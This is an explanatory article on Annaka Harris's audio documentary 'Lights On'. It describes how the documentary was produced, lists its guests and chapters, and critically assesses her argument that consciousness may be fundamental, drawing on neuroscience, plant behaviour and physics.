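# "Lights On": Annaka Harris's audio documentary on consciousness and physics

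## What "Lights On" is and how it was made

*Lights On: How Understanding Consciousness Helps Us Understand the Universe* is an audio documentary written and narrated by the American writer Annaka Harris. Macmillan Audio released it on 18 March 2025, and AudiobooksNow lists its running time as 11 hours and 9 minutes. Over ten chapters, Harris talks to physicists, neuroscientists, philosophers and a few others about whether consciousness is a basic feature of the universe or appears only when matter forms something as complicated as a brain. Most scientists who study the brain assume the latter, as Harris did for most of her life. The documentary follows her change of mind.

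Harris comes to the subject as an editor. In an interview with the audiobook company Audible, *In “Lights On,” Annaka Harris tackles one of the universe’s great mysteries*, she says she began editing and ghostwriting for scientists, mainly neuroscientists, about 25 years ago. She also coached them for talks and went to their conferences. She already knew most of the people she interviews in *Lights On* from this work. Her own book on the subject, *Conscious: A Brief Guide to the Fundamental Mystery of the Mind*, came out in 2019 and became a bestseller.

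### What Harris means by consciousness

Harris uses the word "consciousness" to mean felt experience, the bare fact that being a certain system feels like something. People often use the word for complex thought, self-awareness or decision-making, but Harris leaves these out of her definition. She illustrates it with a snail, which would be conscious if it felt the ground it moves over, or something like hunger, even if it had no thoughts and no notion of itself. She acknowledges that nobody knows whether snails feel anything.

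Her other standard example is the colour blue. In the documentary's introduction, which The Marginalian's *Lights On* (2025) quotes, light of a certain wavelength enters the eye, the brain processes it, and an experience of blue appears. A camera or a computer can also tell blue wavelengths from others and respond differently to them, but we don't usually think that it experiences blue. Detecting light and feeling something are therefore different, at least in principle, and the puzzle is why a brain does both. The title comes from the idea that in some systems, the lights come on from the inside.

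Harris uses the camera to illustrate a distinction, not as a premise of her argument. If consciousness is a basic feature of the universe, the ordinary intuition about the camera is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, because some minimal felt experience would be present in the camera's matter too.

Philosophers call the underlying puzzle of why any physical process comes with felt experience the hard problem of consciousness. Neuroscience has made real progress in identifying which brain states go with which experiences. Harris accepts this, but argues that even a long list of such pairings doesn't explain why any brain state should come with an experience at all.

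The usual scientific answer is that consciousness emerges only when matter is organised in a complex enough way. The physicist Sean Carroll, who appears in the documentary and later interviewed Harris on his podcast *Mindscape*, holds this view. He sees consciousness as a way of describing the collective behaviour of matter once it becomes sufficiently complex and self-referential. The Marginalian compares this to taking a piano apart atom by atom. At some stage it stops being a piano, though no single atom marks the change, so emergence in this sense doesn't need a sharp boundary. Harris doubts that felt experience can work that way, because she finds no sensible place in nature for it to first appear.

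The alternative is that consciousness is fundamental, meaning that nothing more basic makes it up or explains it. In an excerpt from *Lights On* that the arts organisation Pioneer Works published before the release, Harris asks whether consciousness could be an irreducible property of the universe, alongside gravity, electricity and the strong and weak nuclear forces. At face value, this is the fairly modest suggestion that consciousness might belong on physics' short list of basic ingredients. With Carroll, she entertains a much stronger idea, that physics has been describing conscious experiences all along and matter is how those experiences look from outside. Harris uses the word "fundamental" for both ideas, but a reader can find the first reasonable and still reject the second.

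Either version sounds like panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout the physical world. Harris admits the resemblance and says she isn't really opposed to the view. She also concedes some overlap with idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. But she has stopped using the word "panpsychism", and once showed it crossed out on a slide in a conference talk. Her objection is partly a matter of taste, because the word sounds new-age to her and dates from long before modern physics and neuroscience. Her more serious objection is that an "-ism" suggests somebody has already worked out the answer, and she wants people to treat the matter as an open scientific question.

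Harris's own view is hard to pin down. According to the publisher's summary of chapter 9, she believes consciousness is more likely fundamental than emergent. In the Pioneer Works excerpt, she is convinced only that a universe where consciousness is fundamental is possible. She tells Carroll that she has not become convinced, then says a few minutes later that "all the way down" came to seem the most rational answer. She seems to think fundamental consciousness is the likelier hypothesis and to be willing to reason from it, without claiming to have shown it.

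### From a film idea to eleven hours of audio

*Conscious* is a short book, and the audio edition, which Kirkus Reviews (2026) dates to 4 June 2019, runs two and a half hours. In it Harris asked what consciousness is, where in nature it exists and whether artificial intelligence could have it, and she argued that our intuitions are a poor guide to the answers. Outward behaviour can mislead, for example, because a patient whose anaesthetic has failed may lie paralysed and still feel the whole operation. Writing the book left her asking whether consciousness is fundamental, a question she came to think might matter more than the ones she had started with.

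Harris was not ready to change topics when a friend who produces films suggested making one from the book. She doubted that a film would ever appear, and she did not want a conventional documentary, a form she thinks is better suited to things people already understand. But the suggestion gave her a reason to call the scientists and philosophers she wanted to question. She recorded the conversations, planning to draw on the transcripts for the film's dialogue. Her list grew from ten people to 35.

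Harris has given two slightly different accounts of what happened next. In the conversation with Carroll, the producer friend noticed after a few weeks that they would soon have a lot of audio, and that a podcast is much easier to make than a film. Macmillan later became interested in the project as an audiobook. In the Audible interview, the change sounds more gradual, with each conversation leading to the next, some leading to new research and articles, and Harris realising that her own inquiry was the story. The accounts are broadly compatible, and she didn't set out to survey the field in either of them.

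The documentary took three and a half years to make. After speaking to Philip Goff, a philosopher sympathetic to the view that consciousness is fundamental, Harris wanted to check some ideas with a physicist straight away. She went first to Adam Frank because she knew he was open to that view. She also looked for opponents. When she called Carroll to arrange a recording, she told him she would like somebody to talk her out of that view.

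By the end of the interviews, Harris was stuck. Many of the 35 had run to three or four hours, and an earlier collaboration with another producer had broken down because the two wanted different things. Then someone introduced her to Jay Shapiro, a documentary film-maker. He listened to all 35 conversations, started again from the beginning, and had questions for her. Since he lived in Europe and she lived in the United States, they met weekly on Zoom and recorded the calls. About halfway through, they noticed that Shapiro was asking what a listener would want to ask. They rewrote and re-recorded these exchanges and structured the documentary around them. Shapiro, who had joined to help behind the scenes, became its second voice. The credits list both as producers and directors.

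The guests mostly speak off the cuff, while Harris wrote her narration in advance and her exchanges with Shapiro are reworked versions of real conversations. Shapiro's questions help a newcomer follow the argument, but he also helped shape it, so they are not much of an independent test of it.

Harris believes that 19 of the 35 interviews made it into the final version. She says the others were no less interesting but didn't serve the story, and she hopes to release more of them. That is a sensible way to edit a narrative, but it means one can't infer the balance of opinion among scientists from *Lights On*, particularly since Harris knew most of the guests beforehand.

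### The guests and the ten chapters

The number of guests varies with the source. Harris says 19, while the audiobook magazine's review, AudioFile's *LIGHTS ON* (2025), counts 20 experts. The likely explanation is Shapiro. The credits on the site of the publisher Pan Macmillan list 20 people besides Harris, and he is one of them; without him there are 19. (The credits at AudiobooksNow leave out the physicist Carlo Rovelli, apparently by mistake, since the synopsis on the same page names him as an interviewee.)

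Macmillan Audio also released a free preview feed, Harris's *LIGHTS ON AUDIO DOCUMENTARY TEASER*, with a sample of about five minutes from each chapter. The table below follows the feed's chapter descriptions. The lengths come from My Podcast Data's *LIGHTS ON AUDIO DOCUMENTARY TEASER*, a tracking page that recorded an earlier version of the feed in March 2025. They add up to about 10 hours and 20 minutes, some 50 minutes less than the audiobook, so they are only a rough guide to the chapters' relative lengths.

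| Chapter | Subject | Guests in the description | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The Mystery, An Introduction | Neuroscience and philosophy of consciousness, partly a review of *Conscious* | None | 72 |
| 2. Is Consciousness Fundamental? | Whether physics rules the idea out, and whether experiments could test it | Philip Goff (philosopher), Adam Frank (astrophysicist) | 54 |
| 3. The Dance | How philosophy and science steer each other; interpretations of quantum mechanics | Sean Carroll, Brian Greene, Janna Levin (physicists) | 75 |
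| 4. Plants and Parasites | Whether behaviour is evidence of felt experience | Daniel Chamovitz (plant geneticist), Patrick House (neuroscientist), Zoë Schlanger (science writer) | 69 |
| 5. The Self | A silent meditation retreat; how the brain produces the sense of self | Anil Seth, David Eagleman (neuroscientists) | 75 |
| 6. From Signals to Sensations | New human senses and new scientific tools | Eagleman, for his work on added senses | 46 |
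| 7. Memory, Meditation, and Mind | Memory's part in the feeling of being a subject | Christof Koch (neuroscientist), Susan Blackmore (psychologist), Joseph Goldstein (meditation teacher) | 60 |
| 8. Space and Time | Whether space, and perhaps time, arises from something more basic | Carlo Rovelli, Lee Smolin (physicists), George Musser (science writer) | 86 |
| 9. Consciousness as Fundamental | What physics describes; how science could proceed on the hypothesis | Sara Imari Walker (astrobiologist), Donald Hoffman (cognitive scientist) | 65 |
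| 10. The Future of Science | Harris's current view, new methods and a predicted change of paradigm | Harris's own conference talk | 19 |

The descriptions account for 18 of the 19 guests. The remaining one, Sascha Fink, appears in the credits but in no chapter description.

Chapter 4 is a fair example of Harris's method. Plants behave in ways that we might attribute to pain or fear in an animal, yet most of us are sure that they feel nothing. Harris asks why we think consciousness is necessary for the behaviour in one case and not in the other. The March description of the chapter acknowledges that plants may feel something, or that much of what humans do may not need consciousness either.

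The last chapter, by far the shortest, draws on a talk Harris gave in 2023 at "Treating Consciousness as Fundamental", a conference that Goff and Andrei Buckareff organised at Marist College. Carroll, Hoffman and Smolin also presented there, so Harris tried out her conclusions in front of several of her interviewees well before the documentary came out. At least one of them flatly disagreed with her.

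### Plans for a book and a film

When Harris spoke to Audible, friends and interviewers had already asked her for a print version. She was interested in that and in "some sort of film or documentary or television series", but she didn't know where either would lead.

Authors Equity has scheduled a 256-page book, *Unlocking Consciousness: How Solving the Mystery Could Provoke a Scientific Revolution*, for 27 April 2027, according to the distributor Simon & Schuster's page for the book. The description covers the same question as *Lights On* and mentions conversations with Greene, Eagleman, Seth and Rovelli, all guests on the documentary, but it doesn't present the book as a print edition. Much of the material will probably come from the documentary, though how much is a guess until the book appears. No announcement of a film had surfaced by December 2026.

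## Why Harris doubts that brains produce consciousness

Harris told Carroll that she takes eleven hours to make her argument in the documentary. Her interviews and articles give a much shorter version, which starts from two questions from *Conscious*. In *The hard problem of consciousness, in 53 minutes*, an interview for the website Big Think, she asks whether any evidence from outside a system could show conclusively that it is conscious, and whether consciousness does anything, in particular whether it drives our behaviour the way it seems to. Most people would say yes to both. Harris thinks both answers are less certain than they feel, and that the usual view that complex brains produce consciousness depends heavily on them.

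At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Each of us observes felt experience directly only in our own case. Everywhere else we infer it from behaviour and reports, so we tend to find it in systems that resemble us.
2. These signs can fail. A person can have a full inner life and show nothing of it, and one part of a brain may feel things that the speaking part can't report.
3. Feeling may do less than we suppose. Some behaviour that we credit to it starts before we feel anything, and plants behave in similar ways although we assume they feel nothing.
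4. So the belief that consciousness began with complex brains has less support than most scientists think.
5. Consciousness exists somewhere, because we have it. Either some systems have it or all of them do.
6. If only some do, it must first appear somewhere in nature, and every proposed starting point looks arbitrary.
7. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that all systems have it.

Steps 1 to 4 give fairly good reasons to doubt that brains produce consciousness. In steps 5 to 7, Harris tries to get from that doubt to a positive hypothesis, which is much harder.

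### Looking for consciousness from outside

Harris's main example for the first question is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a writer for French *Elle* who had locked-in syndrome. In this condition, a stroke or brain injury paralyses the body, but the person can still see, hear and think. Bauby could move his left eyelid, and his carers worked out a way for him to spell words by blinking. He wrote a memoir this way, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*. Harris says in *The mystery at the heart of consciousness* that it took 200,000 blinks. If he had been unable to move that eyelid, he would have been just as conscious, but nobody could have told by watching him.

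The paralysed surgical patients whose anaesthetic has failed are in the same position, and many come out of it with post-traumatic stress.

Harris also wonders whether patients feel anything during operations where the anaesthetic seems to work. A patient who remembers nothing afterwards may have felt something and stored no memory of it. Harris told Carroll that we can't tell loss of memory from loss of consciousness. She applies the same reasoning to her liver. If its processing felt like something, the feeling would never enter the memories she reports from, so she would sincerely deny having it.

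Researchers know this problem well. Scientific American's *Why consciousness is the hardest problem in science* (February 2026) gives the example of slow-wave sleep, which scientists often use to study unconsciousness. But people woken from it sometimes report dreams, and their reports are the only way to check whether they were dreaming.

But outside evidence goes further than Harris's examples suggest. The same article describes a test in which the neurophysiologist Marcello Massimini and his colleagues send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how the activity spreads. In someone awake or dreaming, it spreads widely and in complicated patterns. In dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, it soon dies out. The team summarised the response as a single number, the perturbational complexity index, and tried it on patients with brain injuries, including some who were aware but outwardly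 unresponsive. Patients with more complex responses were more likely to be conscious. The index is crude, but it works without movement or speech from the patient.

Harris could reply that the index depends on people who can report their experiences, so it picks out brains whose experiences can be reported. I think this reply is correct but limited.

It means the index can't settle whether a plant or a liver feels anything. But very little science shows anything "conclusively". Christof Koch, the neuroscientist in chapter 7, points out in the same article that nobody can see a black hole either, yet physicists still build up good evidence for them. Harris concedes that she can't know conclusively that Carroll is conscious, but believes he is because enough signs point that way. By that standard, the evidence is excellent for Carroll, thinner for a snail and absent for a table, and asking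 only for conclusive evidence hides these differences.

### Split-brain patients

Research on split-brain patients first broke down Harris's intuitions. To treat dangerous epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres connecting the left and right hemispheres, so a seizure on one side couldn't spread to the other. The patients recovered well and seemed normal in conversation.

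The odd results came from questioning the hemispheres separately. In most people the left hemisphere handles speech, while the right controls the left hand and receives whatever appears on the left side of the visual field. If an experimenter flashes a picture on the left, the patient says there was no picture, yet the left hand can point to the matching card. Researchers also used cards and pointing to get opinions and preferences from the right hemisphere that differed from the spoken ones. Harris describes the result as two islands of consciousness, almost as if the surgery had turned one person into conjoined twins.

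If she is right, a human brain can contain experiences that the person sincerely denies having. Carroll offered her the analogy of a tribe that had only heard music from stereo speakers and might conclude that music was a feature of speakers. We could be making the same mistake if we conclude that consciousness is a feature of brains that can talk.

However, a correct answer from the left hand shows that the right hemisphere processed the picture, but not that it felt anything. Harris acknowledged to Carroll that we can't know for sure whether it did. She is less careful in *Consciousness is fundamental*, a 2025 article for the Institute of Art and Ideas, where she treats it as known that the right hemisphere of a patient called Julie has conscious experiences. Her argument only needs this to be possible, so the stronger claim is an unnecessary risk.

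The claim is also disputed. In *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients, who could indicate that something had appeared, and where, across the whole visual field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. On the textbook account, they should have been able to report things on the left only with the left hand. But they couldn't compare two pictures on opposite sides. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves a single conscious person. Other specialists, including Michael Gazzaniga, who did much of the classic work, replied that one hemisphere might be picking up cues from the other, or controlling the hand on its own side. Few such patients remain, so the dispute may be hard to resolve. If Pinto is right, Harris loses her best candidate for a hidden second mind,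 though the cases of Bauby and the surgical patients still support her more modest point about behaviour.

### Feeling after the fact

Harris usually uses fear as her example when she questions whether conscious feelings cause behavior. She says that when we run from a bear, the body's response is well under way before we become conscious of the bear. The feeling of fear arrives at the end of this process, although we assume it is what makes us run. She adds that many people in emergencies notice they are running before they know what they are running from.

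She connects this delay to binding, the brain's merging of signals that arrive at different times into one experienced moment. When someone presses a piano key, the sight, sound and touch reach the brain at different times and take different amounts of time to process, yet the person experiences them together. The brain puts this experience together slightly late, even though it feels like direct contact with the present.

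David Eagleman's button experiment shows how far the brain can alter the perceived timing of events. In the version Harris told Carroll, participants press a button and hear a beep. The experimenters add a tiny delay before the beep and gradually lengthen it. The brain adjusts, so the press and beep still seem simultaneous. When the experimenters suddenly remove the delay, the beep seems to come before the press.

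*Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation* (Stetson, Cui and colleagues, 2006; senior author Eagleman) describes the original experiment, which was somewhat different and used a keypress and a flash of light. Participants did two blocks of 100 trials. On 60% of trials in the baseline block, the flash came 35 milliseconds after the keypress, the shortest delay the computer could produce. In the other block, the usual delay was 135 milliseconds. On the remaining trials, the flash came at varying times before or after the keypress. After every trial, participants said whether the keypress or the flash had come first.

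For each person, the researchers worked out the timing at which "before" and "after" were equally likely answers. After participants got used to the longer delay, this point moved later in 24 of 25 of them, by 44 milliseconds on average. They now tended to say that a flash in that window came before the keypress, although it came after and they would normally have said so.

The team also tried longer delays:

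| Added delay (milliseconds) | Average shift, with standard error (milliseconds) | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 44 ± 7 | Yes |
| 250 | 30 ± 16 | No |
| 500 | 13 ± 16 | No |
| 1,000 | −4 ± 16 | No |

Harris gets the main result right. The beep she describes may be a minor error, but the specialist paper *The critical events for motor-sensory temporal recalibration* also describes the 2006 task with a beep. A 2009 follow-up, *Effect before Cause*, tested clicks and taps as well as flashes. Her claim that the delay gradually lengthened matters more, because it makes the brain sound more flexible than it was. Stetson and colleagues used a fixed delay, participants adjusted to less than half of it on average, and the effect weakened at longer delays. Harris also mentioned an unbeatable game of rock, paper, scissors based on the same effect, which wasn't part of the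 2006 experiments.

When the key instead moved up and tapped the participant's finger, the shift was only 16 milliseconds and fell just short of significance, so acting voluntarily seems to matter. In brain scans, a region associated with detecting conflict was most active when people experienced the reversal. Stetson and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps an unadjusted record of the timing alongside the adjusted one, which fits Harris's claim that conscious experience is an edited version of events.

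The experiment doesn't give Harris enough to conclude that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. It measured when things seem to happen, and a late or misdated experience can still influence what comes next. Fear that arrives too late to make someone start running might keep them running, or make them avoid the same path the next day. Anil Seth, another of Harris's guests, proposes in Scientific American that living things can do only one thing at a time and need to bring together the relevant information to choose what to do. If consciousness helps with that, it could be useful even if it doesn't trigger every reflex.

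Harris also cites a 2013 brain-scanning study in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. She told Big Think that the experimenters could predict their choices up to four seconds ahead. This appears to be a study by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, whose predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Harris says such studies aren't necessary to her point.

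Harris's confidence on this question varies. In the Big Think interview, she says we now know the intuition that consciousness drives such behaviour is wrong. With Carroll, she says that consciousness might not be causal, but that she doesn't know. The evidence supports the second statement much better.

### What plants add

Chapter 4 of the documentary brings the two questions together. Harris's examples in the Big Think interview illustrate the behaviour she has in mind. Researchers grew pea seedlings in a maze shaped like an upside-down Y, so that each root had to take one of two branches. The roots grew towards water, and in one version towards the sound of water alone. The dodder, a parasitic vine, has to wrap itself around another plant to survive. It detects the light passing through nearby leaves and grows towards the more suitable host.

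The original chapter description on Harris's preview feed left open whether plants feel something or people need consciousness less than they think. Its October 2025 replacement keeps only the possibility that plants feel. This makes the chapter sound more like an argument for plant consciousness, although the choice between the two possibilities is more interesting.

Of the chapter's three guests, Daniel Chamovitz seems the most open to plant feeling. Harris told Carroll that Chamovitz thinks some form of it is likely, though he struggled with whether to use words like "seeing" and "hearing" for plants. He also told Harris that anaesthetic blocks the flow of information in a Venus flytrap much as it does in a human brain. The similarity is striking, but it doesn't show whether the flytrap felt anything before it was anaesthetised. According to The Christian Century, Zoë Schlanger acknowledges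 in her book *The Light Eaters* that other scientists think many of the studies she covers overreach. Patrick House has studied *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats less afraid of cats, so his part is probably about animals that don't know the real cause of their behaviour.

Some botanists reject the comparison between plants and animals altogether. In an article from UC Santa Cruz, Lincoln Taiz argues that a nervous system would take a lot of resources and give a plant no advantage. He and his co-authors accept that plants use electrical signals, but say that likening these to a nervous system treats the brain as no more complex than a sponge.

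On the other side, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and Cognition in Plants*, describe a case for taking plant consciousness seriously, based on the premise that sentience could help plants carry out their more sophisticated behaviour. This premise is awkward for Harris because, in her second question, she questions whether feeling does anything useful. If feeling plays no part in behaviour, clever behaviour in a plant is no evidence that the plant feels. The plant examples therefore give her a good reason to distrust behaviour as a guide to consciousness, but they can't also be strong evidence that plants are conscious.

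Harris uses imagination here too. In a passage from the chapter quoted by The Marginalian, she runs up a trail and pictures the conscious beings around her as points of light, like fireflies filling a dark meadow. In the Big Think interview, she describes imagining the plants beside a trail as small animals to see whether her intuitions would change. They did, which shows how easily such intuitions change, but gives no reason to think the new intuition is more likely to be right than the old one.

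### In some things or in all

So far, the argument has only made the usual view less certain. Harris goes further, starting from the observation that consciousness must be in either some systems or all of them. She grants that "some" was a sensible place for science to start. But she told Carroll that when she tried to work out where consciousness could first appear, she ran into paradoxes everywhere and kept meeting the same arguments.

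She didn't spell out those arguments in the conversation, but the earlier steps suggest how they would go. If consciousness starts with simple brains, a worm might feel something and a plant nothing, though both sense their surroundings and respond. If the line depends on behaviour, the two are too similar to separate. If it depends on complexity, somebody has to explain why feeling appears at that level and not slightly below it. Moving the line down to single cells raises the same question. Harris says she came to "all the way down" against her will.

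This is the weakest part of the argument. Locked-in patients show that we can fail to detect consciousness, but it doesn't follow that everything in which we detect none is conscious. We also have independent reasons to think that Bauby was conscious, since he had a human brain and eventually wrote a book, and we have no comparable reasons to think that a stone is.

The difficulty of drawing a line doesn't show that there is no line, or that everything is on the same side of it. Many real differences have blurred edges, like the one between a piano and what is left as it is taken apart atom by atom. Harris's best reply would be that "piano" is our label for an arrangement of atoms, whereas there is either something it feels like to be a worm or there isn't. The reply has some force, because many people find it hard to imagine a halfway case. But if there is no halfway case, the boundary may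 be sharp and in a place we don't yet understand. Water freezes at a definite temperature, which must have looked arbitrary before anyone could explain it.

Scientists have also given reasons for placing the start of consciousness at a particular point. Taiz and his co-authors rely on a model by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, in which experience requires a level of brain organisation found only in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses. That model may well be wrong, and it doesn't solve the hard problem. But putting consciousness everywhere doesn't explain why anything feels like something either. It removes the question of where feeling begins by assuming that it was always there, and raises the question of how tiny experiences could add up to a person's.

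Harris tends to treat "consciousness is fundamental" and "all systems are conscious" as one claim, but neither implies the other. Something could be everywhere and still depend on something more basic. A basic property also needn't be everywhere, since physicists treat electric charge as basic even though neutrinos have none. Harris compares consciousness to gravity, which is both fundamental and universal, but consciousness could be more like charge and present only in some things.

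### How sure Harris is

When Carroll asked Harris for her best argument that consciousness is fundamental, she admitted that she isn't convinced it is. She told him she is definitely convinced that our intuitions about what consciousness is and what it causes come from illusions. She was a little bolder with Audible, saying that she is now open to assuming that consciousness is fundamental. The 2025 article goes further and calls the emergence view "likely false".

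Her answer to Carroll fits the evidence best. Someone could accept everything she says about Bauby, binding and the pea roots and still think consciousness needs a brain. Harris seems to recognise this, since she told Carroll in the same conversation that the emergence view may still be correct.

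## How Harris connects consciousness with physics, and what would follow

Harris, talking to Audible, warned against linking consciousness to quantum mechanics just because both are mysterious, a mistake she thinks many people make. She turns to physics because of a bolder idea, that physicists have been describing conscious experience all along.

This idea is less strange than it sounds, because physics mostly describes what things do. Physicists know electric charge by its effects, such as which way a particle moves in an electric field. Their equations don't describe what charge is apart from those effects. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff compares physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Harris fills this gap with felt experience. She told Big Think that matter "is consciousness at bottom". She told Carroll that experience would have to have a structure,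 since physicists have already discovered so much of it. The mathematics of physics would describe that structure, and she doesn't want to change the mathematics.

In *Consciousness Isn't Self-Centered* (2020), an earlier essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, Harris described consciousness as a field that exists everywhere and interacts with matter, much as spacetime does. Such a field should have effects that physicists could detect. In her newer version, matter simply is experience, so there is no extra ingredient to detect. This is easier to reconcile with known physics but gives experimenters less to look for.

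### Space, time and the colour blue

Harris connects consciousness to current physics mainly through the idea that space is emergent. Einstein's general relativity, the best theory of gravity, doesn't fit with quantum mechanics, and it breaks down at singularities such as the centre of a black hole. Physicists have spent decades looking for a theory of quantum gravity that covers both. In several candidate theories, space is not fundamental. The philosopher Karen Crowther explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Logic That Must Lie Behind a New Physics* (2024) that spacetime would then exist only at our level, as a kind of approximation. Temperature is similar, in that a gas has one but a single molecule doesn't.

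Carlo Rovelli and Lee Smolin, the two physicists in chapter 8, helped develop loop quantum gravity. In this theory, space consists of tiny grains of volume that link up in a network and don't sit inside a larger space. At large scales, the network behaves like the smooth space we know.

Rovelli and Smolin disagree about time. In Rovelli's account, the basic equations contain no time variable and only describe how some quantities change relative to others. Smolin came to think that time is real and basic. He pictures a growing web of events in which earlier events cause later ones, and space arises from their relations. According to The Marginalian, half the physicists in the documentary think that time, like space, may be emergent.

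The disagreement matters for Harris, whose 2025 article for the Institute of Art and Ideas draws on both men and describes the universe as ultimately consisting of fleeting experiences that come in and out of existence. This is easy to picture if Smolin is right, but if Rovelli is right, there is no time at the most basic level for an experience to begin or end in, so it is hard to say what "fleeting" could mean there.

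Harris's own contribution is an analogy with colour. Blue is the brain's way of mapping certain wavelengths of light, and she suggests that space could likewise be its way of mapping something that isn't spatial. She borrows Anil Seth's term "controlled hallucination" to describe how the brain generates the experience while signals from outside constrain it. She also uses the analogy to explain why nobody can picture the extra dimensions in some theories, just as we can't picture colours we have never seen.

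But the analogy treats two different ideas as one. Harris describes blueness as needing somebody to see it, whereas emergent space, if Crowther's description is right, is an approximation that holds at large scales whether or not there are any brains. The Earth was a certain distance from the Sun long before anything lived on it. Rovelli and Smolin could both be right about space even if the brain plays no part in producing it.

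David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the hard problem, also starts from colour in *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World* but reaches a less dramatic conclusion. He argues that "space" refers to whatever plays the role of space. On that view, physicists who find something non-spatial underlying space have discovered what space is, and needn't conclude that it existed only in our minds.

Harris also overstates how much physicists agree. She told Audible that most of them accept that space is emergent, and a little later said that "all the physicists" agree. She cited no survey for either claim. Scientific American describes a "growing number" of physicists converging on the idea, a more modest claim that is probably closer to the truth. The idea is popular among people who work on quantum gravity, but they are a small part of the profession. No experiment has confirmed it either. Quanta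 Magazine estimates that the structure beneath spacetime would show up only at about a trillionth of a trillionth of the size of an atom, which is far too small to probe, so physicists rely on thought experiments.

Even if space is emergent, this may not help Harris. Scientific American's *Spacetime Emergence, Panpsychism and the Nature of Consciousness* argues that it would make the hard problem harder, because our experience is so closely tied to space and time that it is difficult to see how it could arise from ingredients that have neither. Harris can answer that the ingredients are already experiences, but she would still have to explain how experiences with no spatial character add up to somebody seeing a tree to the left of a house.

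### What meditators can tell us about space

Harris had terrible migraines as a girl. She told Big Think that she tried to get closer to the pain in a kind of meditation and found she couldn't really locate it in space. Many experienced meditators report a state of awareness without space or time, and Harris wonders whether they are getting a better glimpse of reality. The podcast site of her husband, Sam Harris, goes a little further and suggests that quantum theory may validate some insights of meditation.

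If these reports are accurate, they are evidence that a person can be conscious without the usual sense of being located somewhere. That removes one possible objection to Harris's picture, which is that an experience without space is impossible.

These experiences are very poor evidence about space itself, because a brain that stops keeping track of space would presumably produce them whether or not space is fundamental.

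Harris says meditators discovered that the self is an illusion before neuroscientists did, and chapter 5 covers her own experience of dropping that illusion, according to the description that accompanies *What If Consciousness Is Fundamental?* (2025), her husband's podcast interview with her. Whether or not she is right, the sense of self is part of experience, so it makes sense to study it by paying attention to experience. Her comparison with the self is limited because this reasoning doesn't extend to the structure of space at tiny scales, which isn't part of experience in the same way.

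Carroll suggested, more cautiously, that meditation and psychedelics might help people question their assumptions without giving them any data about the basic workings of reality. Harris liked this idea, but she didn't want to rule out that they could do more. She wondered whether the developing brain prunes away more direct access to the outside world because it isn't useful for survival, and whether psychedelics might restore it. She called these ideas "big question marks", which seems right.

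### Why she favours many-worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its wave function, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. The measurement gives only one result, and in the textbook account the wave function collapses to it. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses. All the results occur, in separate branches, and each observer sees only one.

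Harris told Carroll, a leading defender of many-worlds, that many-worlds is the best interpretation of quantum mechanics if consciousness is fundamental. She says she came to this view reluctantly, because she found string theory more attractive. The contrast is a bit odd, because string theory is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, not an interpretation of quantum mechanics, so a physicist can accept both.

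She said that many-worlds resolves a lot of issues, but she didn't list them in that conversation. Her other remarks suggest one reason. She wondered whether the wave function of the whole universe could itself be felt experience that takes on all the forms we see. In many-worlds, only the wave function exists and it always follows the same equation, so there is a single thing to identify with experience. The interpretation also fits her opening warning, because it gives conscious observers no special role in causing quantum events.

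Goff sees a serious problem with this kind of identification. The wave function is defined on a mathematical space with three dimensions for every particle, rather than on ordinary space. Goff imagines a simplified universe, unlike the real one, in which every particle has a perfectly definite state, so the whole wave function is located at a single point. If the wave function were experience, this would be a blob of experience with no parts, and removing detail could not turn it into a person's experience of looking at a landscape. Goff is willing to reject an interpretation of quantum mechanics if it can't accommodate consciousness as we know it. Harris starts from almost the same premise but favours the kind of interpretation he doubts.

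Her use of Rovelli also creates some tension. In her 2025 article, Harris says that if consciousness goes all the way down, we should expect everything to be relational, with no truly outside view of anything. This resembles Rovelli's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a system has properties only in relation to other systems. But his interpretation is a rival to many-worlds, which begins with a wave function for the whole universe. Harris can take ideas from both, but they can't both be correct.

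Many-worlds is a respectable minority position. In a survey of more than 1,100 researchers that the journal *Nature* published in July 2025, about 15% chose it, compared with 36% for the older Copenhagen interpretation. The survey doesn't establish which is right, but it shows that Harris is adding one disputed idea to another when she builds on many-worlds, although her basic hypothesis doesn't depend on it.

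### The self and the combination problem

If consciousness is everywhere, there is still the question of how tiny experiences could add up to a person's, which is called the combination problem. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers quotes an illustration by the psychologist William James, in which twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence and each thinks hard about his own word. However closely the men stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

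Harris responds in her 2021 paper *A Solution to the Combination Problem and the Future of Panpsychism* that consciousness never has to combine. She thinks philosophers create the problem by assuming that every experience belongs to a subject. In her view, the idea of a subject comes from the illusion of self.

In the *Nautilus* essay's account, someone with amnesia may lose their name and life story but still feel like a single "I" at the centre of things. Harris thinks this deeper self is also an illusion, and that "subject" is just another name for it. Without subjects, in her view, consciousness is everywhere, like a field, and its content varies from place to place depending on the matter there. Only the content can merge or split, not consciousness itself.

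She tests this on a thought experiment she discussed with Christof Koch, in which their two brains are connected as thoroughly as the two halves of a normal brain. Harris thinks each of them might feel the content of experience gradually expand, as it does when we open our eyes, until both had all of it. She thinks it is wrong to ask whether a new Christof-Annaka person would appear and what would happen to the old ones, because in her view there were no selves to merge.

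Memory explains why we feel like selves anyway. Harris compares the self to an ocean wave, which we treat as a thing although it is a constantly changing process. The brain generates each moment of experience anew, and memory links these moments into what seems to be one continuous person. Most of the body's other experiences, such as any her liver might have, would never enter this sequence.

Harris doesn't expect an abacus, Carroll's example, to have a single experience, because it isn't an integrated system in the way a brain is. Instead, she expects thousands or millions of separate experiences to come and go where the abacus is.

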